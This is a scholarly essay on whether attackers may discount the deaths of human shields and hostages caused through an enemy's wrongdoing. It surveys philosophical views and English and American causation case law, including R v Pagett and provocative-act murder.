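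The revision moved only partway toward Lazar's position on responsibility. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields*, the attacker "may share this responsibility" if it fails to take feasible precautions. This suggests that an attacker that takes every feasible precaution bears no responsibility for the shields it kills. Lazar and Haque argue that such an attacker is responsible for the deaths but may be justified in causing them.

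Just Security's *A Squarable Circle?* defends the paragraph the Department deleted as a correct statement of the law, and reports that a Pentagon official denied abandoning the idea behind it. It also argues that sparing shields can lead to the deaths of other civilians. In August 2016, hundreds of Islamic State fighters escaped from Manbij in Syria in a convoy of 500 vehicles in which they had placed civilians. The US military held its fire, which left the fighters free to kill other people. This is a serious consideration, but it does not require discounting harm to the shields. The fighters' likely future victims also count in full, and if there are enough of them, they could justify an attack on the convoy.

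The third update, in July 2023, appears not to have changed this part of the manual. The changes the Department of Defense announced in *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* concern the duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

Britain's manual gives more support to a discount. It requires attackers to take precautions for the sake of shields, but adds that the enemy's unlawful use of them "may be taken into account" in judging whether the harm was proportionate. Haque thinks this passage is meant for courts judging past attacks, not for commanders planning new ones. He points to its past tense and to a similar passage by the manual's general editor, A.P.V. Rogers, which expressly mentions tribunals. A court might reasonably give soldiers the benefit of the doubt after the event without telling them in advance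 that they may kill more people. Even on Haque's reading, it is unclear whether the court would be giving the shields' lives less weight or only recognizing that the target may have been important.

### Whether the view rules out too many wars

Bazargan discussed a version of this view that concerns enabled harm, which is harm that the enemy chooses to do because we fight. According to what he calls the "Restrictive View", someone else's choice to do the harm is no reason to discount it. A massacre may still count more heavily against the insurgents who carry it out than against the army whose invasion provoked it, because intended harm weighs more than foreseen harm.

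Hurka objected that this view gives the wrong result for suicide bombers. If an invasion provokes suicide bombings and the bombers' own choices make no difference, the invader apparently has to give each bomber's death the same weight as other deaths it causes as a side effect, which is hard to believe. Bazargan replied that we should still discount the bomber's death, for the separate reason that he chose to die. Deaths by a person's own hand should count for much less than deaths people suffer against their will. The people he murders made no such choice, so their deaths keep their full weight. This answers Hurka's objection and helps explain why a volunteer shield is a harder case than a resident trapped in the building.

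Bazargan took more seriously the objection that if we must count in full all the harm the enemy does in response to us, even the standard examples of just wars may be disproportionate. He cited the philosopher David Rodin's remark that the defeat of Nazi Germany may have caused more harm than it averted. The Allies could have avoided the harm that Germany did in fighting them by giving in to its demands. If that harm counted in full against the Allies, their war might have been unjust. Bazargan suspected that the Restrictive View leads to a form of "contingent pacifism", on which virtually every war with a just cause is unjust given how armies now fight. Some pacifists would welcome that conclusion, but he thought the view too strong and rejected it.

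Two points weaken the objection. First, only harm that the enemy would not otherwise have done counts against going to war. Any murders that Germany would have committed in a Europe that had surrendered to it count in favour of fighting, as harm averted. Second, McMahan includes the protection of rights among an act's good effects, so lives lost and saved are not the only things to weigh. Rodin himself concluded that adding up consequences is an inadequate way to judge a war, not that the Allies were wrong to fight. These points do not prove that the Allies' war would pass the test if every death counted in full, and less clear-cut wars might well fail it.

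But the objection applies only to harm that the enemy chooses to do after we attack. Human shields die from the attacker's own weapons, and armies already have to count such deaths in full when the victims are ordinary bystanders. Counting shields the same way would make some attacks unlawful but would not come close to ruling out war. Someone convinced by Bazargan's objection could therefore accept a discount for hostages whom a kidnapper shoots and still refuse one for the people in the flats.

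## The view that the stopper's share is reduced

Coalition bombing in the 1991 Gulf War initially killed around 2,000 Iraqi civilians. According to Hurka, many more died from its after-effects, especially the damage to water filtration plants. The Iraqi government could have prevented some of these later deaths by repairing the plants more quickly, and arguably had a duty to do so. The coalition could have counted all the later deaths against the bombing, or only those that even a dutiful government could not have prevented. It could also have counted the preventable deaths at less than full weight.

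Some people think the stopper is responsible for the arranged harm, but less so than if nobody else had wrongfully contributed to it. This reduction is a *discount*. A discount doesn't require the fixed-sum assumption, because the arranger's responsibility can stay the same.

### Which harms to discount

Hurka imagined a country that repels an invasion from the east. Its western neighbour sees how useful an army can be, and the resulting arms race ends in a war further west. Hurka thought the country would deserve no condemnation for defending itself, even if it foresaw all this. But he also thought that a war's good effects count in its favour even when they depend on other people's later decisions, as when a successful defence persuades other governments not to start wars.

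The narrowest discount he considered applies only when the victim made the wrongful choice. It covers suicide bombers, and volunteers who stand around a military installation to protect it. The volunteers' deaths still matter, so if two installations are equally important and only one has volunteers around it, an army should attack the other.

That discount is too narrow for anyone who wants to discount, even slightly, the deaths of involuntary human shields. Hurka therefore described a wider one that also applies when another person's choice changes how much harm our act does without starting a new harmful process. Guerrillas who hide among villagers increase the number of people a shell will kill, but the shell still does the killing. By contrast, if NATO had fought for Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Soviet military response would have been a new process. Hurka did not discuss sieges, but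 a kidnapper who shoots a hostage during one also seems to start a new process.

| Harm | Discount only for the victim's own choice | Hurka's wider version | Discount for any wrongful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suicide bomber's own death | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deaths of volunteer shields | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deaths of residents above a headquarters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deaths in Iraq that faster repairs would have prevented | No | Yes | Yes |
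| Death of a hostage whom the kidnapper shoots during a police assault | No | No | Yes |
| Nuclear war over Czechoslovakia | No | No | Yes |

Hurka did not choose between these versions, or between them and the view that every death counts in full. He found no abstract argument that favoured one of them, and people's judgements about particular cases conflict too sharply to settle the matter. Critics of the UN sanctions on Iraq after the war said that they had killed 500,000 children. Defenders blamed Saddam Hussein, who could have made fuller use of the UN's oil-for-food programme. Hurka concluded that the sanctions might have been entirely unobjectionable or grossly disproportionate, depending on the size of the discount.

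### What a discount permits

A formula makes the effect of a discount easier to see. Let P be the harm that stopping the arranger prevents, D the harm the stopper does directly to other innocent people, and A the arranged harm. The discount, d, runs from 0 (full weight) to 1 (no weight). Stopping the arranger is proportionate only if

P ≥ D + (1 − d) × A

Suppose that stopping an arranger saves 100 lives, sets off 120 deaths and does no other harm.

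| Discount (d) | Weight of the 120 deaths | Is stopping proportionate? | Most arranged deaths that saving 100 lives could justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | No | 100 |
| 0.25 | 90 | Yes | 133 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | No limit |

The answer changes when the discount, d, reaches one-sixth, so the stopper would need to know whether d should be 10 per cent or 20 per cent. Nobody has derived a value for d, and Hurka's own scale runs from "only a little" to "a lot".

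With a discount of 0.25, stopping the arranger is proportionate even though 20 more people die than if the stopper had held back. Moral limits on killing usually do the opposite, forbidding some killings that would save more lives than they take. Someone who favours a discount can reply that proportionality concerns the harm a person has to answer for, which is not the same as the number of dead.

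It is harder to explain why the discount should apply to only one side of the formula. The arranger usually endangers the 100 people too, so if the stopper holds back, their deaths will also result from the arranger's wrongful choice. If the stopper discounts both groups by a quarter, the comparison becomes 75 against 90, and stopping is disproportionate again. A defender of the discount must explain why the arranger's wrongdoing makes the stopper less responsible for deaths he sets off but not for deaths he fails to prevent. Hurka noticed a similar difference between a war's good and bad effects, but he did not explain it.

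### Later killings and earlier traps

Hurka's wider version gives a discount for human shields but none for hostages, whereas Bazargan and Lazar both thought the case for a discount was stronger for hostages. On what Bazargan called the "Intermediate View", harm we enable counts for less than harm we commit ourselves. An army would then discount an insurgent massacre twice, once because it did not intend the massacre and again because somebody else carried it out. The second reason does not apply to shields, because the attacking army kills them itself. Bazargan allowed that the enemy's wrongdoing in putting them there might still justify some discount.

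His later work makes that harder to accept. In *Moral Coercion*, Bazargan (2014) imagined a villain who grabs three children as shields while trying to kill an innocent enemy. The only way to stop her is to shoot through the children. Bazargan argued that someone who forces another person to choose between two harms is more responsible for the outcome than the person who has to choose, because only the one forcing the choice could have avoided both harms. But he also held, as the 2021 account does, that only the lack of better options reduces the responsibility of the person who has to choose, so that person is no less responsible than if an accident had presented the same choice.

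Bazargan was discussing people who give in to such pressure, but the reasoning seems to apply equally to people who resist it. If so, the three children should be discounted no more than the villagers whom a flood drives into a guerrilla camp, and few people would discount those villagers at all. The hostage is then the better candidate.

### Stoppers with a duty to protect the victims

Bazargan argued that some stoppers' share of the blame is not reduced, even for harm they enable. He imagined police in a small town who have failed to catch a serial killer but are holding his former associate, who has killed far fewer people. She hates him, and if they arm and release her, she will probably find him and kill him, leaving the town with a less prolific killer on the loose. Bazargan thought that no police force could permissibly do this, even if it would save lives.

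He attributed this to the special duty the police have to prevent such crimes. Enabling a killing is ordinarily less serious than committing one, but he argued that it is just as serious for anyone with a special duty to prevent the killing. A police force that enables a murder as a side effect of its work acts no better morally than one that kills an innocent person as a side effect. Promises and friendships can also create such duties.

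Bazargan applied the same reasoning to an army that occupies foreign territory. Because the army governs the inhabitants in practice, it owes them at least basic protection from serious crimes. This duty is as strong as a police force's, though it does not require the army to investigate crimes as police would. The duty holds even if the occupation is illegitimate, since otherwise a tyrant could neglect his subjects on the ground that he had no right to rule them. Bazargan concluded that the occupiers of Iraq had to give full weight to the murders that insurgents committed in response to the 2003 invasion, and to the looting of the National Museum of Iraq that April.

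Bazargan gave two answers to the objection that an occupier is doing everything it lawfully can to prevent the murders. The occupier is at fault for creating a situation in which it could foresee failing in its duty, and it can still prevent the murders by withdrawing. He also denied that occupiers may discount the deaths of involuntary shields, because killing people whom one has a duty to protect violates that duty even more plainly than enabling others to kill them. The occupier may still be justified in going ahead if doing so prevents a sufficiently worse evil, but it has to count the deaths in full.

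Suppose an air force destroys a country's police stations and crime rises. Under the exception, Bazargan would allow it to discount the crimes, because without troops on the ground it does not govern the country. An army that sent in troops and tried to keep order could not discount them. The awkward result is that a government that wanted its war to count as proportionate would have a reason to fight only from the air.

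The exception also covers many of the stoppers for whom a discount would matter most. Police officers outside a besieged building have a duty to protect the hostages, and a hospital has a duty to protect its patients, so for them d is 0. It could even be negative. *Defensive Wars and the Reprisal Dilemma* (Bazargan-Forward 2014), by the same philosopher under his later name, argues that people who have culpably failed to compensate victims for past wrongs may have to give those victims' well-being extra weight.

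### Rebels and foreign rescuers

A common objection to using force to protect another country's citizens is that it will provoke someone else to do worse. In *International Rescue and Mediated Consequences*, Ned Dobos questioned whether this is always a good objection. He used "mediated consequences" to mean harms that come about through the choices of people other than the rescuer, and he considered only cases in which those harms fall on people the rescue was not meant to help.

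Dobos began with rebels whose government is about to murder, torture or enslave them. Their rebellion would succeed quickly with few casualties, but it would also frighten a dictator in another country into killing so many of his own citizens that the rebellion would do more harm than good. Dobos thought the rebels would be justified in rebelling anyway, and not merely excused. He did not argue for this but relied on an intuition that he believed many people share.

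Dobos asked why, if rebels may discount the dictator's victims, a foreign army with the same aims and prospects may not. One possible answer is that an intervening state can better foresee what others will do. English law sometimes holds people liable for other people's wrongdoing that they should have expected. For example, a decorator who left a client's house unlocked had to pay for the burglary that followed. But Dobos found no evidence that interventions provoke more harm than rebellions do, and he thought rebels are permitted to go ahead even when they know what will happen.

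Another answer is that states have a duty of care towards foreigners. An employer who made his head waiter carry the restaurant's takings to a bank at night was liable when a robber injured the waiter, because the employer's duty included protecting him from robbery. But if states had a similar duty to everyone, they could not defend themselves whenever a successful defence would lead their neighbours to fight each other. Dobos answered that a state may give extra weight to its own citizens, and rebels to the people they fight for. Foreign rescuers usually have no such tie to the people they rescue, so they might have to weigh everyone equally. A state that had armed and financed the dictator it now opposes, however, would have a special duty to his victims.

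Finally, rebels who hold back may die, whereas rescuers can stay at home. Dobos replied that if a person may defend herself, she may normally hire a bodyguard or accept a stranger's help, and the helper may do what she could have done. A police officer might have to refuse, because he must protect everyone in his jurisdiction equally, but not all states have accepted a similar duty. Dobos concluded only that nobody has yet given a good reason why rescuers must always count mediated harms that rebels may discount.

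The argument shows that rebels and rescuers are more alike than people assume, but not that either may discount the harm they provoke. A reader who is sure that rescuers must count that harm could conclude that rebels must count it too. Dobos's premise also seems to need a very large discount, since he set no limit on how many people the foreign dictator might kill. His suggestion that rebels may favour their own people is not really a discount in the sense used here, because it increases P instead of reducing A. It would also apply equally well if the rebellion's distant victims died in an accident.

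### Whether a discount would discourage shielding

An argument from incentives offers, in principle, a way to find d. In *On the Morality of Killing Human Shields*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2026) argues that attackers may discount the presence of shields "to some degree". He rejects both the claim that only the side using shields is responsible for their deaths and the argument that the first victim of a rights violation must bear the harm rather than pass it on to another innocent person. His own argument is rule-utilitarian: it judges acts by the rules that would have the best results if people followed them. A rule that allows a discount would discourage the use of shields and keep armies that break the law from gaining a large tactical advantage. The right value of d would then be the one with the best results.

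The Israeli legal scholars Amnon Rubinstein and Yaniv Roznai similarly argued in *Human shields in modern armed conflicts* (2011) that current law and its application put civilians in more danger. In a newspaper article, *Human shields*, they accepted that a democracy must often fight with one hand tied behind its back, but complained that shielding ties both. They called for "proportionate proportionality", a more realistic interpretation of the rule for attacks on shielded targets.

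Artz (2012), in *A Chink in the Armor*, a student note in a law journal, went much further. She compared armies that use human shields to gamblers at a slot machine, who keep playing because they occasionally win. Some attackers hold back and others don't, so shielding works often enough that armies keep doing it. Artz concluded that attackers should never let shields keep them from a military objective, so that armies would eventually stop using the tactic.

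In *On Human Shields* (Boston Review, 2014), Lazar replied to this kind of argument that the Israeli army must not use civilians a second time, after Hamas had allegedly used them as shields. Proportionality permits harm to innocent people only as a side effect. If an army kills shields to deter future shielding, their deaths become a means, and harming people as a means is much harder to justify.

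Huemer could answer that an attack on a shielded headquarters would show that shields don't work even if all the residents survived, so the attacker does not need their deaths. This is a good answer to the charge that the attacker intends to kill them, but a weaker one to the residents themselves. A discount matters only when the attack would be disproportionate without it, and in those cases the residents die for the sake of a policy that may protect other people later. They did not choose to be shields and can do nothing to change the enemy's tactics.

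Lazar also doubted that anyone could know the long-run effects, and there are several reasons to agree. Dorf on Law's *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law and in Domestic Criminal Law* (2014) predicted that many countries would refrain from killing unlimited numbers of shields even if the law allowed it. At least one case supports this prediction. In August 2016, the US military let the Islamic State convoy leave Manbij because of the fighters' human shields, even though the Department of Defense's manual still said that harm to shields could not make an attack disproportionate.

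A partial discount might even put more people in danger. Suppose that destroying a headquarters would save 30 lives. If the shields' lives count fully, 31 shields are enough to make the attack disproportionate. With a discount of 0.25, the commander using them needs 41. If he can easily find ten more people, the discount will not deter him. Artz's comparison with gambling also counts against a partial discount, because attackers who applied one would still hold back sometimes, and on her theory occasional success keeps commanders using the tactic. Only a complete discount would avoid this, but it would permit any number of deaths.

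Rubinstein and Roznai themselves pointed out that shielding can help the side that uses it in two ways. The attacker may hold back, or he may attack and kill civilians, whose deaths the shielding side can use as propaganda. A discount reduces the first benefit but gives the shielding side more opportunities for the second.

None of this proves that discounts fail to deter. The former US Air Force lawyer Charles Dunlap argued, in the debate with Haque that Just Security described, that Haque's stricter approach would encourage the enemy to use more involuntary shields. But Artz reasoned from general principles of behavioural science, not from a comparison of armies that discount with armies that don't. The closest evidence concerns a different incentive, the hope of foreign rescue, which some writers claim encourages groups to start rebellions they would otherwise avoid. Dobos cites research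 by Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams that found no evidence that the norm of humanitarian intervention had caused violence that would not have happened anyway.

A discount would also give attackers a reason to call the civilians they kill shields, because those deaths would then count for less. Gordon and Perugini, in *The Politics of Human Shielding*, studied infographics that the Israeli military spread on social media during the 2014 Gaza war, and argued that the label helps to legitimise lethal force. Van Schaack, in *Human Shields*, warned that attempts to remove the advantages of shielding were undermining proportionality and the presumption that people are civilians. If a discount leads attackers to apply the label more freely and so to kill more civilians, those deaths also belong in Huemer's calculation of which rule has the best results.

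## English law: a reasonable response leaves the harm with the first wrongdoer

In October 1770, on the evening of a fair at Milborne Port in Somerset, a youth named Shepherd threw a lighted squib, a small firework, into the covered market, where it landed on a gingerbread stall. Willis picked it up and threw it across the market to protect himself and the gingerbread. It landed on the stall of Ryal, who threw it away to save his own goods. It struck Scott in the face, exploded and put out one of his eyes. Scott sued Shepherd, and in *Scott v Shepherd* (1773) he won by three judges to one.

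Chief Justice De Grey reasoned that Willis and Ryal were not free agents, because they had to act at once for their own safety. William Blackstone, who wrote the *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, dissented. His main objection was technical. Scott had sued in trespass, which Blackstone thought covered only immediate injuries, and two other people had thrown the squib after it left Shepherd's hand. But Blackstone also thought Scott could have sued Ryal. Willis and Ryal could have brushed the squib to the ground or thrown it out through the market's open sides, and he did not think fear for oneself or one's goods justified injuring a third person.

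These opinions are compatible on the point that matters to someone stopping an agent. Shepherd could be liable for starting the danger and Ryal for passing it on carelessly, without anyone working out how much of the injury each was responsible for. English criminal courts still avoid that calculation, so they do not apply a discount. In the Court of Appeal's *Wallace, R v* (2018), Lady Justice Sharp quoted an earlier ruling that the criminal law "is not concerned with questions of apportionment". Judges ask whether the accused's act contributed significantly to the death, and when someone else's response intervened, the answer often depends on whether that response was reasonable.

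### When a later act breaks the chain

A *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for "new intervening act", is a later act that breaks the chain of causation between a wrong and a harm. According to the case summary *Pagett, Regina v*, Lord Justice Robert Goff explained the term as an act so independent of the accused's act that the law should regard it, and not the accused's act, as the cause of death. That describes the effect of such an act but gives little help in recognising one.

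The usual test comes from *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A later act normally relieves the first wrongdoer of criminal responsibility if it is free, deliberate and informed, and if the person who does it means to exploit the situation and is not working with the first wrongdoer. A nurse who injects poison believing it is medicine is not informed, so the poisoner who filled the syringe remains responsible. Likewise, someone who sets a trap like Davis Lu's remains responsible if an administrator disables an account without knowing about the trap. An act that fails the test can still relieve the first wrongdoer of responsibility, but only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

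The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, in a passage from "Finis for Novus Actus?" (1989) that Cherkassky quotes in *Kennedy and Unlawful Act Manslaughter* (2008), describes a man who murderously attacks another and leaves him for dead, although the injuries are not fatal. A second attacker, acting independently, then kills the victim. Williams held that only the second attacker has killed him, even if the first knew this would probably happen.

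If police storm a building and the kidnapper then shoots his hostage, the shot is normally free, deliberate and informed. So although the officers are a but-for cause of her death, they have not caused it in the sense a homicide charge requires. This resembles Gewirth's principle of the intervening action, but Hart and Honoré's test requires the later choice to be free as well as knowing. A person who shoots back in self-defence knows he is shooting, but his choice is not free, so the gunman who forced him to shoot cannot rely on it to escape responsibility.

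### *R v Pagett*

The leading English case, *R v Pagett* (1983), involved a human shield. According to the Court of Appeal, Gail Kinchen was 16 and six months pregnant by David Pagett, who was 31, when she left him in June 1980 and returned to her mother and stepfather in Birmingham. Shortly after midnight on 12 June, Pagett went to their house with a shotgun and shot her stepfather in the thigh. He forced her mother to take him to the flat where Gail was visiting a friend, then drove off with both of them. The mother got out when police found the car. Pagett took Gail to his own flat, fired at police cars outside, and told the police he would shoot her and himself. He later brought her onto the balcony with an arm round her neck and threatened to kill her if the police did not leave.

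Two armed officers, Detective Sergeant Sartain and Detective Constable Richards, waited on the landing outside Pagett's door. He came out pushing Gail in front of him and pointing the gun at the officers. They told him several times that they were armed and to drop the gun, then retreated to the top landing, where they could see almost nothing in the dark. They heard Gail scream that he was going to kill her. A figure started up the stairs towards them. Richards shouted to Pagett to stand still, and Pagett fired.

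The officers fired back, Pagett fired again, and they returned fire again. The officers fired nine shots in all, instinctively and without taking particular aim. Pagett's shots hit the banister and deflected into the ceiling, and the officers' bullets missed him. Three hit Gail, whom he was using as a shield, though the officers could not see this. She died after more than a fortnight in intensive care, as NZPA's *Girl shot by police dies* reported.

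In March 1981 the jury acquitted Pagett of murder but convicted him of manslaughter, two kidnappings, three attempted murders and a firearms offence. The judge sentenced him to 12 years for each, to run at the same time. Manslaughter, like murder, requires the accused to have caused the death, and Pagett appealed, arguing that the police had killed his human shield. His counsel proposed that nobody should be guilty of homicide unless he, or someone acting with him, fired the fatal shot. The appeal court rejected this rule. California's courts reach a similar result through the doctrine of provocative-act murder.

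The trial judge had told the jury that Pagett caused Gail's death if they found certain facts. These included that he fired first, that his shots caused the officers to fire back, and that in doing so the officers acted in reasonable self-defence, in the performance of their duty, or both. On appeal Goff approved this approach. He took from Hart and Honoré two kinds of act that do not break the chain:

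- *Reasonable self-preservation.* In two older cases, from 1842 and 1909, the victim died while trying to escape from the accused's violence, and the courts held that the accused had caused the death. Goff saw no difference in principle between running from an attacker and fighting back. Nor did it matter to him that the person who died was somebody other than the attacker or the defender.
- *Performance of a legal duty.* Counsel had cited no English authority for this category, so Goff relied on principle. An officer who acts to prevent a crime or make an arrest is responding to the wrongdoer and not acting independently of him. The officer's act must be reasonable in all the circumstances.

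### Kennedy's syringe and Wallace's acid

Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died shortly afterwards. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007) the House of Lords, then the highest court, quashed the conviction. Lord Bingham held that the law generally treats informed adults of sound mind as able to decide for themselves how to act. He allowed exceptions for the young and the vulnerable, and for duress, necessity, deception and mistake, but none of them applied to Bosque, who knew what was in the syringe and chose to use it.

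Cherkassky accepts the outcome but finds the reasoning hard to reconcile with other cases. Bosque's injection was entirely foreseeable, since nobody prepares a syringe of heroin for any other purpose. When someone jumps from a moving car to escape an attacker, judges hold the attacker responsible if a reasonable person could have foreseen the jump. Hart and Honoré's test explains the difference, because under it foreseeability matters only when the later act was not free, and Bosque was not under the kind of pressure that an attacker puts on someone in a car.

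Berlinah Wallace's case was harder. In September 2015 she threw sulphuric acid over her former partner, Mark van Dongen, as he lay in bed. The acid left him paralysed from the neck down, almost blind and in constant pain. Doctors in Belgium, where euthanasia is legal, told him that the paralysis was permanent. He asked for euthanasia, and they ended his life in January 2017. Prosecutors charged Wallace with murder. The trial judge withdrew the charge from the jury because she thought that van Dongen's decision and the doctors' act had both broken the chain of causation between the attack and his death. In 2018 the Court of Appeal disagreed and ordered a new trial.

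A judge at an earlier hearing had compared van Dongen to a man who throws himself off a cliff to escape the pain after an attacker handcuffs him there and sets him on fire. The trial judge saw two differences. The man on the cliff was about to die anyway, and he had only moments to decide, whereas van Dongen had lived for more than a year after the attack and applied for euthanasia at least a month before his death. The appeal judges gave more weight to the fact that van Dongen's injuries still dominated his life. Wallace had forced on him a choice he would never otherwise have faced, so a jury could find that the choice was not free in the sense that breaks the chain of causation. Bosque's choice was different because it was not a response to terrible circumstances that Kennedy had created.

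The ruling meant only that a jury could find Wallace had caused the death. At the retrial, the jury acquitted her of murder and convicted her of the acid attack.

Most stoppers are more like van Dongen than Bosque, in that somebody else's wrong has left them with bad options. A hospital that knowingly sets off a saboteur's trap may deliberate for hours and choose with full information, but it would be strange if the hospital's careful thought relieved the saboteur of responsibility for the patients' lost records. The saboteur's responsibility does not, however, show that the hospital chose well.

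### What Pagett's guilt proved about the police

An unbroken chain of causation from the first wrongdoer to the harm does not show that the person who responded is innocent. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, makes the more general point that a physical sequence from one person's act to a death does not show that the person deserves blame, or that anyone else should be exonerated. In Wallace's case, the appeal judges emphasised that they were deciding whether she was responsible, not whether the doctors were. They also quoted a textbook's statement that a person who intervenes without breaking the chain "may also become liable".

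Medical cases show that the first wrongdoer can remain guilty of a death even when careless treatment contributed to it, and that the doctor can still be at fault. In *R v Smith* (1959), Smith, a soldier, stabbed another soldier with a bayonet and pierced his lung. The men carrying the victim dropped him twice, and the medical officer missed the seriousness of the wound and gave the wrong treatment. The court upheld Smith's murder conviction because the victim was still bleeding from the wound when he died. Simester thinks both Smith and the medical officer could in principle be guilty of homicide offences.

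The officers who shot Gail Kinchen also needed a justification. Self-defence ordinarily justifies force against an attacker, and she had attacked nobody, so they needed another reason for firing towards her, such as the immediate danger to their lives and their inability to see her. But they had seen Pagett holding her in front of him a few minutes earlier and had just heard her scream. The jury's verdict against Pagett probably implies that it thought their shots were reasonable, but the officers were not on trial, and the verdict did not bind the court that later considered a claim against the police.

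Gail's mother brought such a claim. Pullman's BRMB Radio report, *Case of preganant teen killed by police* (1990), said that a High Court judge had blamed the police and awarded the mother £8,000. Statewatch's *New developments in West Midlands investigation* (1991) adds that the judge, Mr Justice Hodgson, accused the force of deliberately suppressing a senior officer's 1980 internal report on the shooting.

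Hodgson's decision and Pagett's conviction can both be right. The jury had to consider whether the officers reacted reasonably once Pagett had fired at them in the dark. A force can be at fault for how it planned and ran an operation even if its officers had no better option at that moment. Civil courts have found such faults in other cases, such as *Rigby and another v Chief Constable of Northamptonshire* (1985), where the police were liable for firing a gas canister into a shop to flush out a dangerous man without having fire-fighting equipment there.

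The table sets out the two questions separately.

| Case | Later act | Did it break the chain? | Position of the person who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scott v Shepherd* | Willis and Ryal throw the squib on | No | Blackstone thought Ryal could be sued |
| *Smith* | The medical officer gives the wrong treatment | No | Simester thinks he could be guilty of an offence |
| *Pagett* | The officers return fire | No | A civil judge later blamed the police |
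| *Kennedy* | Bosque injects himself | Yes | He harmed only himself |
| *Wallace* | Belgian doctors carry out euthanasia | A jury could find that it did not | They acted lawfully in Belgium |

Civil courts are also more willing than criminal courts to hold someone responsible for a mistake that is followed by another person's choice. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), police officers negligently tried to arrest a suspect on a busy street, and he knocked over a passer-by while resisting. The Supreme Court held the police liable because they should have guarded against exactly that kind of struggle. The kidnapper's later choice may therefore protect officers from a homicide charge but not the force from a compensation claim.

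### Whether "not free" means "justified"

Goff called the officers' return of fire involuntary. That is plausible for men who shot by instinct on a dark landing, but his second category also covers acts that nobody would ordinarily call involuntary. Suppose a police marksman watches a kidnapper for an hour, decides that the danger to the hostage is worth accepting, and fires, killing the hostage. The marksman had time to think and could have held his fire. If his shot does not break the chain of causation, the reason seems to be that we think he was right to fire, and calling the shot "not free" is then a misleading way of calling it justified.

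Williams's article strengthens this objection. He argued that one person can give another reasons to act, and make the act much more likely, without causing it. Lord Bingham relied on that passage in *Kennedy*. By the same standard, a kidnapper gives the marksman an excellent reason to fire but does not cause him to. The legal philosopher Michael Moore, whose views Simester discusses, attacks the test from the opposite direction. Moore argues that choices have causes like any other event, so a free choice cannot cut off the causes that came before it. If he is right, it is hard to see why Kennedy did not cause Bosque's injection.

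Wallace's case also supports the objection. Belgian law let doctors refuse to carry out euthanasia, so they had no duty to end van Dongen's life. The Court of Appeal answered that the officers in *Pagett* were "surely not obliged to fire" either, and that both the doctors and the officers had acted lawfully. This greatly weakens the idea that duty had taken away their freedom. The judges seem to have cared more about whether the doctors and officers were allowed to act as they did.

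This would be a serious problem if anyone then argued that the officer is not to blame because the kidnapper caused the hostage's death. If the kidnapper counts as the cause only because the officer's shot was justified, that argument is circular.

The best reply is to admit that the test includes a moral judgement and to make that judgement first. Simester's distinction between direct and indirect causation gives a reason to do so. Direct causation is a continuing physical sequence, such as the bleeding in *Smith*. In indirect causation, the accused's act contributes to a harm through some other process. Pagett's pellets went into the ceiling, so no such physical sequence ran from his gun to Gail's wounds. In indirect cases, Simester argues, judges are deciding when to hold one person responsible for what another process or person did, and they cannot settle that by appeal to any fact about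 physics or free will.

Simester thinks the rule about free choices protects people from having others make them guilty. He cites a case in which an estate agent lawfully put up a "For Sale" board and a rival then added a second, which made the display illegal. The House of Lords quashed the first agent's conviction because he had no control over what his rival did. A kidnapper, by contrast, can usually end the siege by putting down his gun, and the police have to choose whether to shoot only because he does not. Simester does not apply his principle to considered police shots, but this difference is a good reason not to let the kidnapper use a justified shot to escape blame.

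A court can then avoid the circle by first asking whether the marksman's shot was reasonable, taking the hostage's life into account. If it was, the marksman has a justification, and the kidnapper cannot use the shot to escape responsibility for the hostage's death. The marksman's innocence therefore doesn't depend on the kidnapper's guilt.

The objection also goes too far in treating "not free" as a synonym for "justified". The medical officer's treatment in *Smith* was not justified, and a terrified officer who fires wildly may act wrongly but foreseeably. The first wrongdoer does not automatically escape responsibility in either case. Justification matters most when the response was calm and well informed, as the marksman's was.

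The reply is less satisfactory if the marksman's calm decision was a bad one. Goff did not say that every unreasonable response breaks the chain of causation, and the Court of Appeal stressed in 2018 that he had not fixed the outer limits of the rule. But if a bad enough decision did break the chain, the kidnapper would become less guilty because the police had blundered. That seems to rely again on the assumption that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide between them.

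Canada's Supreme Court took a broader approach in *R v Maybin* (2012). Two brothers had beaten a man unconscious in a bar, and a bouncer then punched him in the head. He died, and the medical evidence could not show whose blows had killed him. The court held that a judge could find that the brothers had caused the death if the general kind of intervention and the risk of harm it brought were reasonably foreseeable. It treated the independence of the bouncer's act as one consideration, not a separate test. Simester thinks Canadian law has lost sight of the rule about free choices, and he may be right about cases where someone hits an unconscious man for no good reason. There seems to be much less reason for a kidnapper to benefit from a marksman's mistake when his own threats brought the marksman there.

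## Provocative-act murder in the United States

In much of the United States, a robber whose gun goes off by accident and kills a shop assistant is guilty of murder. Under the *felony-murder rule*, prosecutors do not have to prove that he meant to kill anyone, because he chose to commit a dangerous felony. Courts have disagreed about whether the rule applies when a shopkeeper or a police officer fires the fatal shot. In California it does not, but a robber can still be guilty of murder if he did something so dangerous that it provoked the shooting. This is *provocative-act murder*, the nearest American counterpart to the reasoning in *Pagett*.

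### Why California needed the doctrine

On the night of 2 October 1962, Johnnie Carpenter was about to close his petrol station when he heard someone yell "robbery". He took a revolver out of his desk. James Ball came into the office and pointed a gun at him, and Carpenter immediately shot Ball, fatally wounding him. Carpenter then went to the door, saw an unarmed man running from the vault with a moneybag, and shouted at him to stop. When the man kept running, Carpenter shot and wounded him. Carpenter later identified the man as James Washington, and a jury convicted Washington of robbery and of murdering Ball, his accomplice.

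The California Supreme Court upheld the robbery conviction but, by five votes to two, reversed the murder conviction. Chief Justice Traynor (1965), in *People v. Washington*, relied first on the penal code, which applies the felony-murder rule to murder "committed in the perpetration" of a robbery. Carpenter had killed Ball to prevent a robbery, not to carry one out. Traynor also thought the rule exists to deter felons from killing carelessly or by accident, and that punishing them for killings by their victims does not serve that purpose.

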